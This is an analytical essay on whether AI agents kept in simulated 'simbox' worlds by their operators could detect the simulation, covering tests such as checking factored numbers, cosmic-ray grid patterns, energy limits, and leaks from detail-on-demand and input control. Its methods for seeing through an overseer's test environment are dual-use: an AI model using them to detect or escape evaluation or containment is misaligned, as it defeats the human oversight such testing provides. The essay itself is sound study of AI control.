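This is a strong argument about facts of the world the AI lives in. The shadows in Alexandria and Syene differ because the Earth is round, and the trainers have no control over the sun. But a simulator who wanted the villagers to believe in a flat world could build one, and their belief would be true.

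The villager is less likely to discover the truth about the outside by accident, so its motive for seeking that truth matters more. A search is worth making only if the chance of success multiplied by the value of success outweighs the effort. A villager who agreed with Schwarz would put the chance near zero and keep treating fevers. Religion could also discourage the search. In Cannell's openly religious world, the false god could tell the inhabitants to devote themselves to their work, which might keep them from spending too long on what lies beyond their world.

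Fear could also stop an agent from investigating. In *That Alien Message*, people decide not to probe their universe for bugs in case they accidentally shut it down. One of Cannell's commenters gave readers the same advice about our own universe, because whoever runs it might delete us. But only an agent that already takes seriously the idea that it is in a simulation would have this fear, so fear can't keep an agent ignorant from the start.

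### Signs that a world is real

In his most detailed case, Soares discussed in 2022 the idea of putting an AI through nine nested simulations in the hope that it would mistake the real world for a tenth. He asked readers to imagine slow and rather stupid aliens doing this to a copy of the reader's mind, and to consider how the copy would know when it had finally got out. He gave three signs and warned that there would be others.

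Size is one sign that a world is real rather than simulated. The real world is the first one large enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI and its operators came to exist. It also has far more computing power than the AI. The AI can check this by experiment, for instance by watching how fluids flow, which takes a lot of computation to simulate.

An intelligent response on a vast scale would also be hard to fake. Suppose that a superintelligent AI makes some trades on a stock market, and within a day a billion more trades follow in response, each with human intelligence behind it. The simulation's operators could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but they would find it implausibly hard to invent how people would respond to a strategy beyond any human trader.

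The remaining sign is that the laws of the real world are simple. Soares thinks the source code of Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up blocks and build with them, is probably much more complicated than the laws of physics. An AI in Minecraft could therefore recognise it as the sort of place that is more likely to exist inside a simulation than on its own.

Solomonoff induction can make this comparison more exact. Let *G* be the length in binary digits of the shortest program for the game, and *P* the length of the shortest program for our physics. Let *L* be the number of further digits needed to pick out this game from everything that our physics gives rise to. Each extra digit halves a hypothesis's weight, so before any other evidence comes in,

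odds that the game has makers = 2^(*G* − *P* − *L*) to 1

In Cannell's *Pac-Man* example, *G* is very small, so the perfect reasoner concludes that only the game exists. Minecraft has a much longer program, and many of its details, such as the humanlike figures and the English words on signs, make more sense together if people made them. Soares said he wasn't sure of the result. *L* is also large, because Minecraft exists only in histories that happen to produce some very particular people.

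Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the three signs in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They add that our world's physics and evolved primates are the kind of thing that could produce an AI, whereas the laws of Minecraft are not. titotal thinks that one could in theory build a powerful AI inside Minecraft, but somebody would still have to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the plan would fail even if the AI still suspected a higher simulator, since it would have no particular reason to believe that this simulator cares what happens to people. Soares allows that operators could in principle fool the AI by tampering with its mind, though he thinks this would be extremely difficult. He also thinks a suspicious AI could set traps for them, for example by factoring a very large number.

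### An agent that never leaves

The AI in this plan can compare the real world with the smaller worlds it came from. The villager has only ever known one world and will never see a larger one, but it can still ask whether its world is large enough to explain how it came to exist.

Suppose the villagers study anatomy for several centuries. The operators compute the villagers' minds in a separate program, so the heads the anatomists open may contain nothing that could produce a thought. The anatomists' failure to explain thought would become strong evidence that their minds depend on something outside the village only when they had few places left to look. Early in a science, such a failure means little. Medieval people couldn't explain their own minds or origins by anything they had discovered in nature, although their world was large enough to contain the explanation.

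The villager can learn less from how others respond to it. In Cannell's plan, the other villagers are agents too, so they respond to a clever act with real intelligence, though only as much as a village has. An agent living alone among simple programs would be better able to notice something odd, because it could compare its neighbours with itself and might wonder why they never think of anything it hasn't taught them.

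Simplicity is the most useful of the three signs to an agent that never leaves its world, since it can get a standard of simplicity from mathematics without having seen another world. A critic of Cannell's 2010 post explained that to persuade the inhabitants that nobody made their world, a simulator must grow it from a very simple beginning, because anything more complicated would suggest a designer. The critic doubted that anybody could run such a world from its beginning up to civilisation with a feasible amount of computation. If the simulator used approximations to save time, the inhabitants could find traces of them.

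Cannell answered that physics already provides the simple beginning, and that the simulation could start only a few generations before the period of interest. But then the simulator has to write the earlier history and decide all the details that simple laws would otherwise have settled. It would be hard to save computation and also avoid arbitrary detail. Cannell's village, with its magic and its ready-made past, saves computation, but the villager might well find its world arbitrary. This alone wouldn't prove that anybody designed it. Our own physics contains quantities that nobody can explain, and few physicists conclude that someone chose them.

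### Simulators "dumber than me"

One critic was sure only of not living in a simulation written by agents "dumber than me," and Cannell asked how anyone would measure that. He also denied that simulators need to be as intelligent as the agents they control, since a few guards can control a large prison. With good search software, he thought, one operator could monitor the thoughts of a vast number of agents. The prison comparison only partly supports his point, because guards have to keep prisoners from leaving, not from knowing that they are in prison.

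Another commenter asked the critic, "Not even agents with really fast computers?" The critic accepted the point and restricted the claim to worlds where computation uses noticeable resources. With unlimited computation, a stupid simulator could take some simple laws, run them exactly from the beginning and wait for intelligent life to evolve. It would need no shortcuts, invented history or interventions, so inhabitants would find no trace of its stupidity. But anyone who builds a simulation on Earth has limited computing power and must decide what to leave out. An inhabitant more intelligent than the builder could detect these shortcuts, if it can examine the parts of its world where the builder took them.

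## What could it learn by experiment and computation?

An agent has to go and look for a builder's shortcuts, because it can't find them just by thinking for longer. A villager with unlimited paper could work out everything its diaries imply, including much that nobody in the village had noticed. But if it has never observed anything that depends on what lies beyond the hills, its calculations won't tell it what is there.

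Information theory has an exact version of this limit, the data processing inequality. Let *T* be the truth about the agent's situation, *D* everything the agent has observed, and *C* whatever it computes from *D*. If *I*(*T*; *D*) is the amount of information that *D* carries about *T*, then

*I*(*T*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *D*)

If two worlds are observationally equivalent, the agent's observations contain no information about which one it lives in. Computing on those observations cannot add any, however powerful the computer.

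A real agent can still learn a great deal by computing, because it hasn't worked out everything its observations imply. Suppose the village chronicle records a solar eclipse on the day the village was founded, 300 years ago. A villager who has measured how the sun and moon move can calculate where both stood on that day. If the calculation puts the moon far from the sun, perhaps the chronicler lied, or the moon used to move differently, or the operators wrote the chronicle without doing the astronomy. The villager already had the chronicle and the measurements, but needed the calculation to see that they conflict. To find out which explanation is right, it needs new evidence, such as a chronicle from another town.

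Mathematics needs no observations. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A villager with enough time could do the same without leaving its hut. But the hypothesis is true in every world, simulated or not, so the proof would not help the villager tell which kind it lives in.

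### Answers that are easy to check

The agent can run an experiment by having its world perform a computation. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, so a correct answer is evidence that someone or something did the computation.

The usual example is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The obvious way to factor 8051 is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first 22 don't divide it evenly, and the 23rd gives 8051 = 83 × 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. A shortcut is to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The fastest known methods for large numbers develop this trick by searching for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number.

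As numbers get longer, the work of finding their prime factors grows much faster than the work of checking them. In September 2026 the engineer Stephen Weis factored a 270-digit number, and *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, each 135 digits long. Anyone can check them with about 18,000 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which might take a few days with a pencil. Finding them by trying the primes in order would take more than 10¹³² divisions.

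An agent could use this in the simulated town described earlier, where the computers are only screens connected to a machine outside. It could ask its computer to factor a number several hundred digits long, then multiply the factors that appear on the screen. If the product matches the original number, the agent knows that something did a large amount of work, because fake factors would fail this check.

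The agent has to choose the number carefully. It would learn nothing from the number that Weis factored, because the operators could look up the answer, or from a product of two large primes if the operators had watched it multiply them. Tossing coins for the digits is not safe, since the operators control the coins and could make them produce a number whose factors they already knew. The agent could instead take digits from the square root of 2, starting at a distant place picked on a whim, because those digits are fixed mathematically and the operators cannot change them to give a number with factors they know.

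One number isn't enough, because most are fairly easy to factor. Half are even, and only about one in 900 random 270-digit numbers is the product of two primes with at least 90 digits each. The agent can't tell beforehand which ones these are, so it should submit a few thousand and insist on an answer for every one.

If all the answers are correct, the agent has a lower limit on the computing power behind its world. It still doesn't know how fast the computation runs, because Cannell's operators can pause the world, and the agent's clocks would stop too. A calculation that took the operators a year could seem to the agent to take a second.

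The agent also hasn't learned whether its world is simulated. Good computers in an unsimulated town would return the same factors, so this result is about equally likely in either world unless the simulator is short of computing power. Such a simulator could fail the test. If the town's computer multiplies as fast as its makers advertise but never factors a 100-digit number, which a real machine of that speed could do in hours, the agent has reason to doubt that the advertised circuits are there.

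All this assumes that the simulator doesn't interfere with the agent's multiplication or its memory of the result. Operators who can do that could make the agent accept wrong factors, so they wouldn't need to find the right ones.

### How hard factoring is in late 2026

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it because long searches for a fast method have failed. In October 2026, AI systems refuted another belief with that kind of support, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a certain logic puzzle takes exponentially many steps to solve. Researchers had relied on it to argue that many other problems were hard.

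Within a day, Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, used the counting method behind the refutation to prove a new upper limit on how long factoring takes. The best earlier guarantee for a method that uses no random choices was about *N*^(1/5) steps to factor a number *N*. For any fixed power of *N*, however small, Rousseau's algorithm takes fewer steps once *N* is large enough, and a computer has checked the proof. This is a large advance in what mathematicians can guarantee, but it doesn't make factoring faster in practice, because programmers already had a method that seemed to be faster still, though nobody could prove that it always would be.

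That method is the general number field sieve. Its estimated number of steps is

exp(*c* × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

where *c* is about 1.92. In November, Google's AI research system Cogentic proved that a method with random choices but no errors achieves a formula of this form. Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, calls such methods Las Vegas algorithms, because their running time varies but their answers are always right. The catch is the size of *c*, which Yang (2026), in a Chinese report titled *Google Research Releases Six Mathematics Papers Completed by AI*, gives as 105. For a number of 2,048 bits (617 digits), the size that commonly protects online traffic, the new guarantee comes to around 10¹⁹⁰⁰ steps. Trying every possible divisor would take about 10³⁰⁸.

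Better engineering also raised the practical factoring records. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported the factoring of a 260-digit number at the start of September, and Weis factored a 270-digit number about two weeks later. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips (GPUs), and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to roughly 1,100 chips running together. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, but that 2,048-bit numbers remain secure. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimated on 1 December that a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as Weis's. At his rate, factoring one would take about a trillion GPU-years.

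Shor's algorithm would factor such numbers quickly, but it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. In late November, AI companies were rumoured to have found a fast method for ordinary computers. The result that emerged was a quantum algorithm for a different family of codes. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) says he has no specific information about any imminent danger to current encryption, only rumours that he can't entirely dismiss. Epoch AI's *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms* still lists the problem as unsolved.

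So correct answers for a few thousand random 2,048-bit numbers would be impressive by the standards of 2026, but the agent would have to decide whether they were evidence of enormous computing power or of a better method. It might be able to settle this, because mathematics is the same inside and outside the simulation, and the agent could discover any fast method that the operators know. But whether anyone can build a quantum computer depends on the physics outside, which the agent may have no way to study.

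### Cosmic rays on a grid

An agent can also look for marks that a particular method of simulation would leave on its world. Physicists have some idea what these might be, because they already simulate pieces of our universe a few femtometres across (a proton is nearly two femtometres across). They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together, on that grid.

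In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) supposed that somebody had simulated our universe in the same way, and asked what we would notice. The computation required grows roughly with the fifth power of the region's width and inversely with the sixth power of the grid spacing. Halving the spacing therefore takes about 64 times as much computation, so a simulator has a strong reason to use the coarsest grid that will do.

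A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, because more energy means a shorter wavelength, and a grid can't represent waves much shorter than the distance between its points. A grid also makes a fast particle behave a little differently when it moves along an axis than when it moves along a diagonal. This difference is tiny for slow particles, whose wavelengths are far longer than the spacing. The best place to look for it is therefore in the highest-energy cosmic rays, the fastest particles anyone has detected.

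These particles already have a natural energy limit. Protons above about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts, the energy of a gently tossed baseball, lose energy by colliding with the faint radiation that fills space, and fewer particles do reach Earth at very high energies. The grid's own limit can't be below the energies astronomers have recorded, or those particles couldn't exist. From this, Beane and colleagues conclude that the grid spacing is at most about 10⁻¹² femtometres, or 10⁻²⁷ metres. The inverse of the spacing is then at least about 10¹¹ GeV in the units particle physicists prefer.

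If the spacing is close to that value, the grid should also skew the directions of the most energetic rays, giving their pattern across the sky the symmetry of a cube. If the spacing is much smaller, collisions with the background radiation remove the fastest protons before the grid can affect them noticeably, and the pattern disappears. From a perfectly even sky, we could therefore conclude only that any grid is finely spaced. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, still lists a direction-dependent energy limit as something to look for.

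Beane and colleagues also considered the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, which in 2012 seemed slightly more magnetic than theory predicted. A grid could have produced that difference, but only with an inverse spacing of about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV. That grid would be thousands of times too coarse to allow the cosmic rays we observe. An agent looking for signs of a simulator should therefore be wary of treating every anomaly as evidence of one.

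The test assumes that the simulator used a rigid cubic grid and the method of calculating on it that needs the least computation. Beane and colleagues concede that only the very earliest universe simulations would be so crude. Standard corrections already hide some of the effects they calculated, but the limit on energy would remain. A grid of another shape would leave a different pattern, and a simulation without a grid would produce neither the energy limit nor a pattern.

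Even a cubic pattern in the sky wouldn't prove that anyone built the universe, since space might simply be like that. The villager could find such a pattern more easily if its world were made of large cubes. It might notice, without a telescope, that spilt water spreads in a diamond instead of a circle. But having lived with such water all its life, it might not find this strange until it had learned enough geometry to ask why water spreads farther north than northeast.

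### The energy a simulation would need

Perhaps an agent could show that simulating its world would take more energy than anyone could supply. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza tried to show this for our universe in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025). He used the principle that erasing one bit of information in a computer at a given temperature takes at least a certain small amount of energy.

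Vazza considered three simulations of different sizes. The first, of the whole visible universe, would need far more energy than the visible universe contains. The second covers only the Earth. According to a limit on how much information can fit into a body of a given size and energy, the Earth could hold up to about 10⁷⁵ bits. At the temperature of empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, each bit requires at least about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. Just setting up the simulation would then take about 2.5 × 10⁵² joules, as much as would be released by converting the entire mass of more than 100,000 suns into energy.

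His third simulation is a coarser Earth, with only as much detail as our experiments could reveal. Our finest probes are high-energy neutrinos, particles from space that can pass through the planet. He required the simulation to reproduce what detectors have recorded of them, and found that even this version needs an astronomically large amount of power. He concluded that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours, whatever its technology.

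Vazza acknowledges that a universe with very different physics might manage it. That possibility removes most of the argument's force, because the energy required per bit is a fact about our physics, which a simulator's computers need not obey. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) likewise treats an external programmer as bound by our computational limits, which is a reasonable way to get an answer but is still an assumption. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) points out that people inside a simulation can't know whether the enormous numbers they calculate would be trivial for whoever runs it.

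The villager could get this inference badly wrong. Suppose the best calculating device in its world is the abacus. The villager might estimate how many beads it would take to keep track of every leaf in the forest, find that the kingdom doesn't have enough wood to make them, and conclude that nobody could be simulating the village. Even if its arithmetic were perfect, the conclusion would be false, because the operators are running the village on machines that the village's physics doesn't allow.

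Vazza's second assumption is that the simulator must compute the whole planet down to the chosen level of detail. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* estimates that simulating every atom in the observable universe would take more than 10⁸⁰ operations a second, while simulating one human mind would take only 10¹⁵ to 10²⁰. A simulator interested in minds could avoid nearly all of that computation by simulating the surroundings only when somebody examines them. Vazza's calculations show that our universe is not a complete simulation run by people in a universe like ours, but they are much weaker evidence against a simulation that uses far less computation and contains only a few people who believe they live in a large universe.

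### Does undecidability rule out a simulation?

In 2025 a group of physicists claimed to have proved by logic that our universe can't be a simulation, however much computing power it used. Their argument relies on undecidability, the fact that some well-defined problems have no general method of solution. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No program can do this correctly for every program. The logician Kurt Gödel had earlier proved a related result, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

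Faizal and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, apply these results to physics roughly as follows:

1. A complete theory of physics would consist of axioms from which space, time and everything in them follow by calculation.
2. By Gödel's theorem and its relatives, some truths don't follow from any such axioms.
3. So some facts about physical reality lie beyond all calculation.
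4. A simulation does nothing but calculate.
5. So the universe is not a simulation.

The third step is flawed. Gödel's theorem concerns what can be proved about a system, and a simulator can run a world without proving anything about it. In the Game of Life, for example, cells on a grid turn on and off by a few simple rules. The game is easy to program, and the program computes each generation from the last. Yet whether a pattern will ever die out is undecidable, which means that no method can answer the question for every starting pattern.

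*Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a published reply, makes this objection and explains that Faizal and colleagues would need to show that some process in nature can't get from one moment to the next without the answer to an undecidable problem. Physicists call such a process hypercomputation. Theorists have described devices that would do it, but nobody has shown that one could exist. Unless nature contains such a process, undecidable questions limit what we can know about the universe but don't prevent a computer from running it. This reply seems right, and it removes most of the support for the original argument.

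But suppose an agent did find something that looked like hypercomputation. In the village, it might be a magic spring that bubbles whenever someone describes to it a procedure that will eventually stop. The villagers test it on hundreds of procedures and it is never wrong. Can they conclude that no ordinary computer runs their world?

No finite number of correct answers from the spring could prove to the villagers that something in the village goes beyond computation, because the operators could fake the answers. The operators' computer could run each procedure for a very long time, make the spring bubble if the procedure stopped, and keep the water still if it hadn't stopped by then. The villagers would catch a mistake only by running a procedure for longer than the operators did and seeing it stop. So they could at most conclude from the spring, as from the factoring check, that the operators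 have a great deal of computing power.

The physicist David Wolpert starts from the opposite assumption to Faizal and colleagues. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis* (2024), he accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could calculate how any physical system will behave. He asks what the theorems of computer science imply about universes that contain computers.

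Wolpert proves that a universe could contain a computer that simulates that same universe, including the computer. His proof uses Stephen Kleene's result from the 1930s that a program can, in effect, obtain a copy of its own instructions and compute with them. A simulated world therefore doesn't have to be simpler than the world that simulates it, contrary to a common intuition. It is even mathematically possible that we are in a simulation run by ourselves. There would then be two identical copies of us, and Wolpert considers it meaningless to ask which of them is really us. So an agent can't conclude from the theory of computation alone that its world is too complex to be a simulation.

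Wolpert also draws on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting problem to almost every question about what a program does. It implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program simulates a given universe. Even an agent that escaped and obtained the operators' software would have no guaranteed way to confirm that the software had produced its world.

Wolpert's theorem about self-simulation is compatible with Vazza's calculations, even though it seems to allow what they rule out. Wolpert's proofs assume computers with as much memory as they need, while Vazza's calculations assume that every bit requires energy. Anyone who uses Vazza's result to argue against a simulator must assume that the simulator's computers have the same energy requirements.

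## What can be hidden by controlling what it perceives and is taught?

An agent in a simulation chooses its own experiments, but the operators supply the results. They also decide which books the village owns and what its teachers know. This is input control, the operators' choice of everything the agent perceives and is taught. If input control were perfect, no amount of intelligence would help the agent learn the truth, which can be proved in a few lines. Real operators would make mistakes and take shortcuts, so it also matters how much they can get wrong before the agent notices.

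### Why the odds cannot move

Suppose that the operators run the village without ever interfering. Now imagine a second village that nobody runs, where the rules of the operators' program are simply the laws of nature. These two worlds are observationally equivalent: whatever the villager does, every possible observation is exactly as probable in one as in the other. It follows that the villager can never learn which one it lives in:

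1. At any moment the villager has a history, which is the full list of what it has done and observed. The probability of that history in a given world is a product, with one factor for each action and one for each observation.
2. The villager chooses each action on the basis of its history so far. The same history makes the same action equally probable in both worlds, so the factors for the actions are equal.
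3. The factors for the observations are equal because the worlds are observationally equivalent.
4. The whole history is therefore equally probable in both worlds, and its likelihood ratio is 1.
5. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by 1.

If the villager starts with odds of 1 to 9 that it lives in the simulated village, its odds will be the same after a million observations. The proof covers every experiment the villager could choose, so a more intelligent villager that chose better experiments would still have the same odds.

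The agent keeps its original estimate of the odds that its world is simulated, rather than concluding that it isn't. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers imagines that zoos have replaced 90% of their zebras with perfect holograms. A visitor who knows this should be 90% confident of seeing a hologram, even when looking at a real zebra. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, reasons the same way about a gene with no noticeable effects. If *x*% of people carry it, anyone who hasn't been tested should be *x*% confident of carrying it.

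A flawless simulation would not convince an agent that its world is real if the agent had learned from a book that most minds like its own live in simulations. Operators who want the agent to believe its world is real have to control what it reads as well as what it perceives.

### What the proof leaves open

For every simulation that runs without interference, however crude, there is a possible unsimulated world that looks the same from inside. If the operators save work by copying hillsides, that world is one whose laws happen to repeat hillsides. No observation can tell the two apart, but an observation can rule out other unsimulated worlds that the villager considers.

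Suppose that the villager divides a million units of belief among three possibilities and then finds two identical hillsides:

| Possible world | Belief before | Belief that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated, and hillsides never repeat | 899,990 | 0 |
| Simulated, and the operators copy hillsides | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Unsimulated, and the laws of nature repeat hillsides | 10 | 10 |

The discovery leaves the odds between the last two worlds at 10,000 to 1, as the proof requires, but it raises the villager's confidence that it lives in a simulation from 10% to 99.99%. The proof guarantees only that some doubt will remain. To keep suspicion low, the operators need a world equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to an unsimulated world that the villager finds plausible.

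### How small leaks add up

A world can be nearly equivalent to a plausible one and still give itself away. Suppose that in the world the villager thinks it lives in, one iron nail in 101 comes out of the forge with a flaw. The operators never programmed flaws, so every nail in the village is sound. A sound nail is then 1.01 times as likely in the simulation, and nobody would think twice about one. But after 1,000 nails, if each is independent evidence, the odds have grown by a factor of

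1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

A villager who started at odds of 1 to 9 in favour of a simulation would now be at about 2,300 to 1. One who started at 1 to 1,000,000 would reach even odds after about 1,400 nails.

The nails have to be independent evidence, and they may not be. If one smith made them all, the villager may conclude only that the smith is very skilled. The villager would need nails from many smiths, and perhaps sound horseshoes and hinges too.

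The evidence from the nails also adds up quickly because every nail shifts the odds in the same direction. Suppose instead that the operators' random number generator is slightly biased, so that a tossed coin lands heads 50.5% of the time instead of 50%. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.01 and each tail multiplies them by 0.99, so the two almost cancel. On average, the villager would need about 200,000 tosses to change its odds as much as 1,000 nails did. At one toss every ten seconds for eight hours a day, this would take about ten weeks. The villager is therefore more likely to detect something the operators left out than a slight error in their approximations.

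The villager also has to know how often nails fail in a world that nobody built, but it has only ever seen one world. If every nail it has seen was sound, it will expect sound nails. A theory of iron could change that expectation, but the villager would have to work the theory out or learn it from someone. The operators can therefore hide flaws in the world by controlling what the villager learns about how an unbuilt world would behave.

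### The research world of 2010

Cannell's two designs use these kinds of control to different degrees. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he wanted the agents to do useful research, for instance on faster computers or on uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). That research would require something like modern science, so he couldn't keep them from learning what a computer is. He relied instead on making their world consistent enough that it would be rational for them to believe they were humans in an ordinary universe with no creator.

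Cannell argued that even if somebody told an inhabitant the truth, it would be irrational for the inhabitant to believe it. That is usually right, because people make such claims in unsimulated worlds too, so the claim alone hardly changes the odds that the world is simulated. The inhabitant would have better reason to believe it if the person could also correctly predict where lightning would strike for the next ten nights.

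Agents who understand computers might build AI and then wonder whether somebody had built them. To make this less likely, Cannell suggested that the operators could alter the agents' data on the brain so that brains looked far more powerful than ours, and could make the agents' computers weaker. Artificial minds would then seem a long way off. This would also discourage the agents from running their own simulated worlds, which would use up the operators' computing power without bringing anyone closer to a result.

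Cannell admitted that too many such changes would make the agents less useful for the research he wanted. He proposed splitting them into communities, some studying the brain in a world where computers lagged far behind, and others studying computers in a world where brains seemed much more powerful. Each group would then have a distorted view of the other's subject. One of his commenters thought the results would still be almost useless, because a cure for cancer that works in a slightly different universe may not work in ours, and people would have to test everything again.

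### Filling in detail when somebody looks

A simulated world can be consistent without being complete. Bostrom describes how a simulator could leave most of it out. It could omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form, since people can observe so little of them. It may have to simulate ordinary objects in inhabited places continuously, but it could invent microscopic detail when somebody uses an electron microscope, because that person usually can't check the view against the rest of the microscopic world.

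This takes little computing power because the senses take in so little information. Bostrom estimates that a human's senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, while simulating the brain would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. A simulator with enough computing power to run a mind can therefore easily generate what that mind perceives. Cannell made a similar argument in reply to the commenter who expected the inhabitants to build microscopes. He thought a microscope would add little computation, because an eye looking through one receives no more information than an eye looking at the stars.

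Keeping all these views consistent with one another is difficult. In Chalmers's example, if a bowl of ice melts while nobody is there, the simulator only needs to calculate the temperature of the water a day later. If somebody watches the ice, the simulator has to model the melting, and if somebody films it for later study, the model must be far more detailed. A hurricane is harder to simplify because it leaves traces on everything around it. A simplified hurricane would leave slightly different traces, which somebody could in principle analyse to detect the shortcut. *Online Appendices for Reality+* adds that simulators have much more leeway if they control which observations people make and when.

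In the village, the evidence might be in an old oak. The operators started the village recently and never simulated the summers of two centuries ago, so when a villager fells the tree, the operators have to invent its pattern of wide and narrow rings. The villager then compares the rings with an oak from the next valley, the beams of an old barn, and the chronicle's list of bad harvests. If the dry summers had really happened, all of these would agree on their own. The operators can make them agree too, but they have to keep a record of every ring they invent and check each new one against it, and the record grows with each villager who investigates.

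Bostrom makes one exception to detail on demand, for devices that people design to use unobserved microscopic events to produce a result they can check. His main example is the computer, and he thinks a simulator may have to represent every computer continuously, down to its individual logic elements. A mature civilisation would easily have enough computing power for this, but the builders of a simbox might not. Leaving computers out of the simulated world reduces the computing power they need and also keeps the idea of computation from the inhabitants.

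But people in a low-technology world can discover hidden detail in other ways. In the nineteenth century the friar Gregor Mendel spent several years crossing pea plants in a garden and counting their offspring, and he inferred that each plant carries hidden units of heredity. If the villagers' peas follow the same laws as ours, the operators have to track the genes of every plant whose descendants somebody might count. The operators could instead give peas a simpler law of heredity, but then villagers who inferred that law would be right about how peas work in their world.

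### The simbox of 2022

The 2022 post, also called *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, relies much more on keeping knowledge from the agents. Cannell had stopped asking them for inventions and instead wanted to find out which AI designs produce minds that care about others. An agent doesn't need to know any real science for that.

Simboxes could range from text adventures, in which the agent types commands and reads the results, to worlds as vivid as the one in *The Matrix*. In most of the elaborate ones, magic takes the place of engineering. A good magic system is a hard intellectual puzzle, and agents have a reason to solve it because the solution gives them power. It can also include counterparts of specific technologies, such as a doomsday spell for nuclear weapons or resurrection for uploading. The judges can then see whether a mind is inventive, and what it does with a dangerous invention,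 without giving it knowledge that would be dangerous outside the simulation.

Under strict information rules, agents would generally live and die in the world where they began. For most agents, the operators would let only a score, or nothing at all, out of that world. Only an agent whose value clearly outweighed its risk could take everything it knew into another world.

Cannell also expects the agents' senses to help hide the truth from them. A mind that grew up in a cartoon would learn to see cartoons, and he thinks it would have no more reason to accept our world as real than we have to accept one with four dimensions of space. This is a good argument that crude graphics won't arouse suspicion, but a weaker one about what the agent can conceive. People can't see in four dimensions, but mathematicians often reason about them, and the physicists in *That Alien Message* reason about five.

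Some parts of the plan would leak information. To save computer memory, the operators might run 100 copies of one mind in 100 separate worlds and pool what the copies learn. Cannell notes that each copy would then learn almost 100 times as fast as otherwise expected. He also suggests that memories from the other copies could surface as dreams, and that this might be useful. A villager who dreamed of a spell nobody in its world had ever tried, and then found that it worked, would have good evidence that its knowledge was coming from somewhere else, even if it wrongly credited a helpful spirit.

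The worlds would also carry traces of their authors. Human writers would design each world as a text, with help from language models, and an engine would turn the text into cities and blades of grass. Cannell also allows for "divine intervention" by people who enter the world as characters to guide the agents' early training. Each of these channels may be narrow, but the nails show that a narrow channel can be enough if it stays open for a long time.

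### A genius in 400 BCE

Cannell's main argument that the agents would stay ignorant is that a mind's abilities depend on what it has learned. If a genius such as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann were raised in a village around 400 BCE, he says, they might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer. Modern people inherit the knowledge of about 100 billion earlier lives, while an equally talented villager would inherit very little. Cannell therefore thinks there is almost no risk that agents with similarly little knowledge would break out of the simulation.

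The argument is convincing about one person in one lifetime, because nobody invents mathematics, electronics and programming alone. But the descendants of villagers from 400 BCE built computers about 2,350 years later, and some of them began to ask whether they were living in a simulation. If a simbox runs for many generations and its inhabitants can write, they can accumulate knowledge as we did. The operators would have to stop the run in time or make some discoveries impossible.

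Cannell concedes in a footnote that a superintelligence with vast computing power could perhaps infer roughly what the outer world is like within a single short life, rather than over generations, by simulating many possible outer worlds and comparing them with what it had seen. He estimates that this would take about as much computation as all of networked human civilisation, which the operators would almost certainly notice.

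He adds that a well-designed world might not leak enough information for the method to work. His example is a superintelligence inside an Atari game, much like the reasoner in *Pac-Man*, which could know humanity only as one faint possibility among multiverses populated mostly by aliens. Withholding information is a better defence than relying on the amount of computation the method needs, because computation gets cheaper but can't make up for missing observations.

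### Having the idea and having evidence for it

People imagined illusory worlds long before anyone could build one. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) says that even somebody who regards physics as the only true knowledge has to agree with Descartes that the perceived world could be an elaborate hoax. In the seventeenth century, with no machine to suggest the idea, Descartes described a demon that creates this hoax by input control, determining everything its victim sees, hears, feels, smells and tastes. The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who lived only a few generations after Cannell's imaginary villager, told of dreaming that he was a butterfly and then wondering whether he was a butterfly dreaming that he was Zhuangzi.

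These examples suggest that the idea comes from ordinary experience. People who dream have been fooled by a world that wasn't there, and people who carve toys have made small things for a purpose. With only some reflection, they can ask whether their own world is a dream or was made. Even if the operators removed the word "simulation" from the language, they could hardly keep a mind that is supposed to plan and invent from dreaming and making things.

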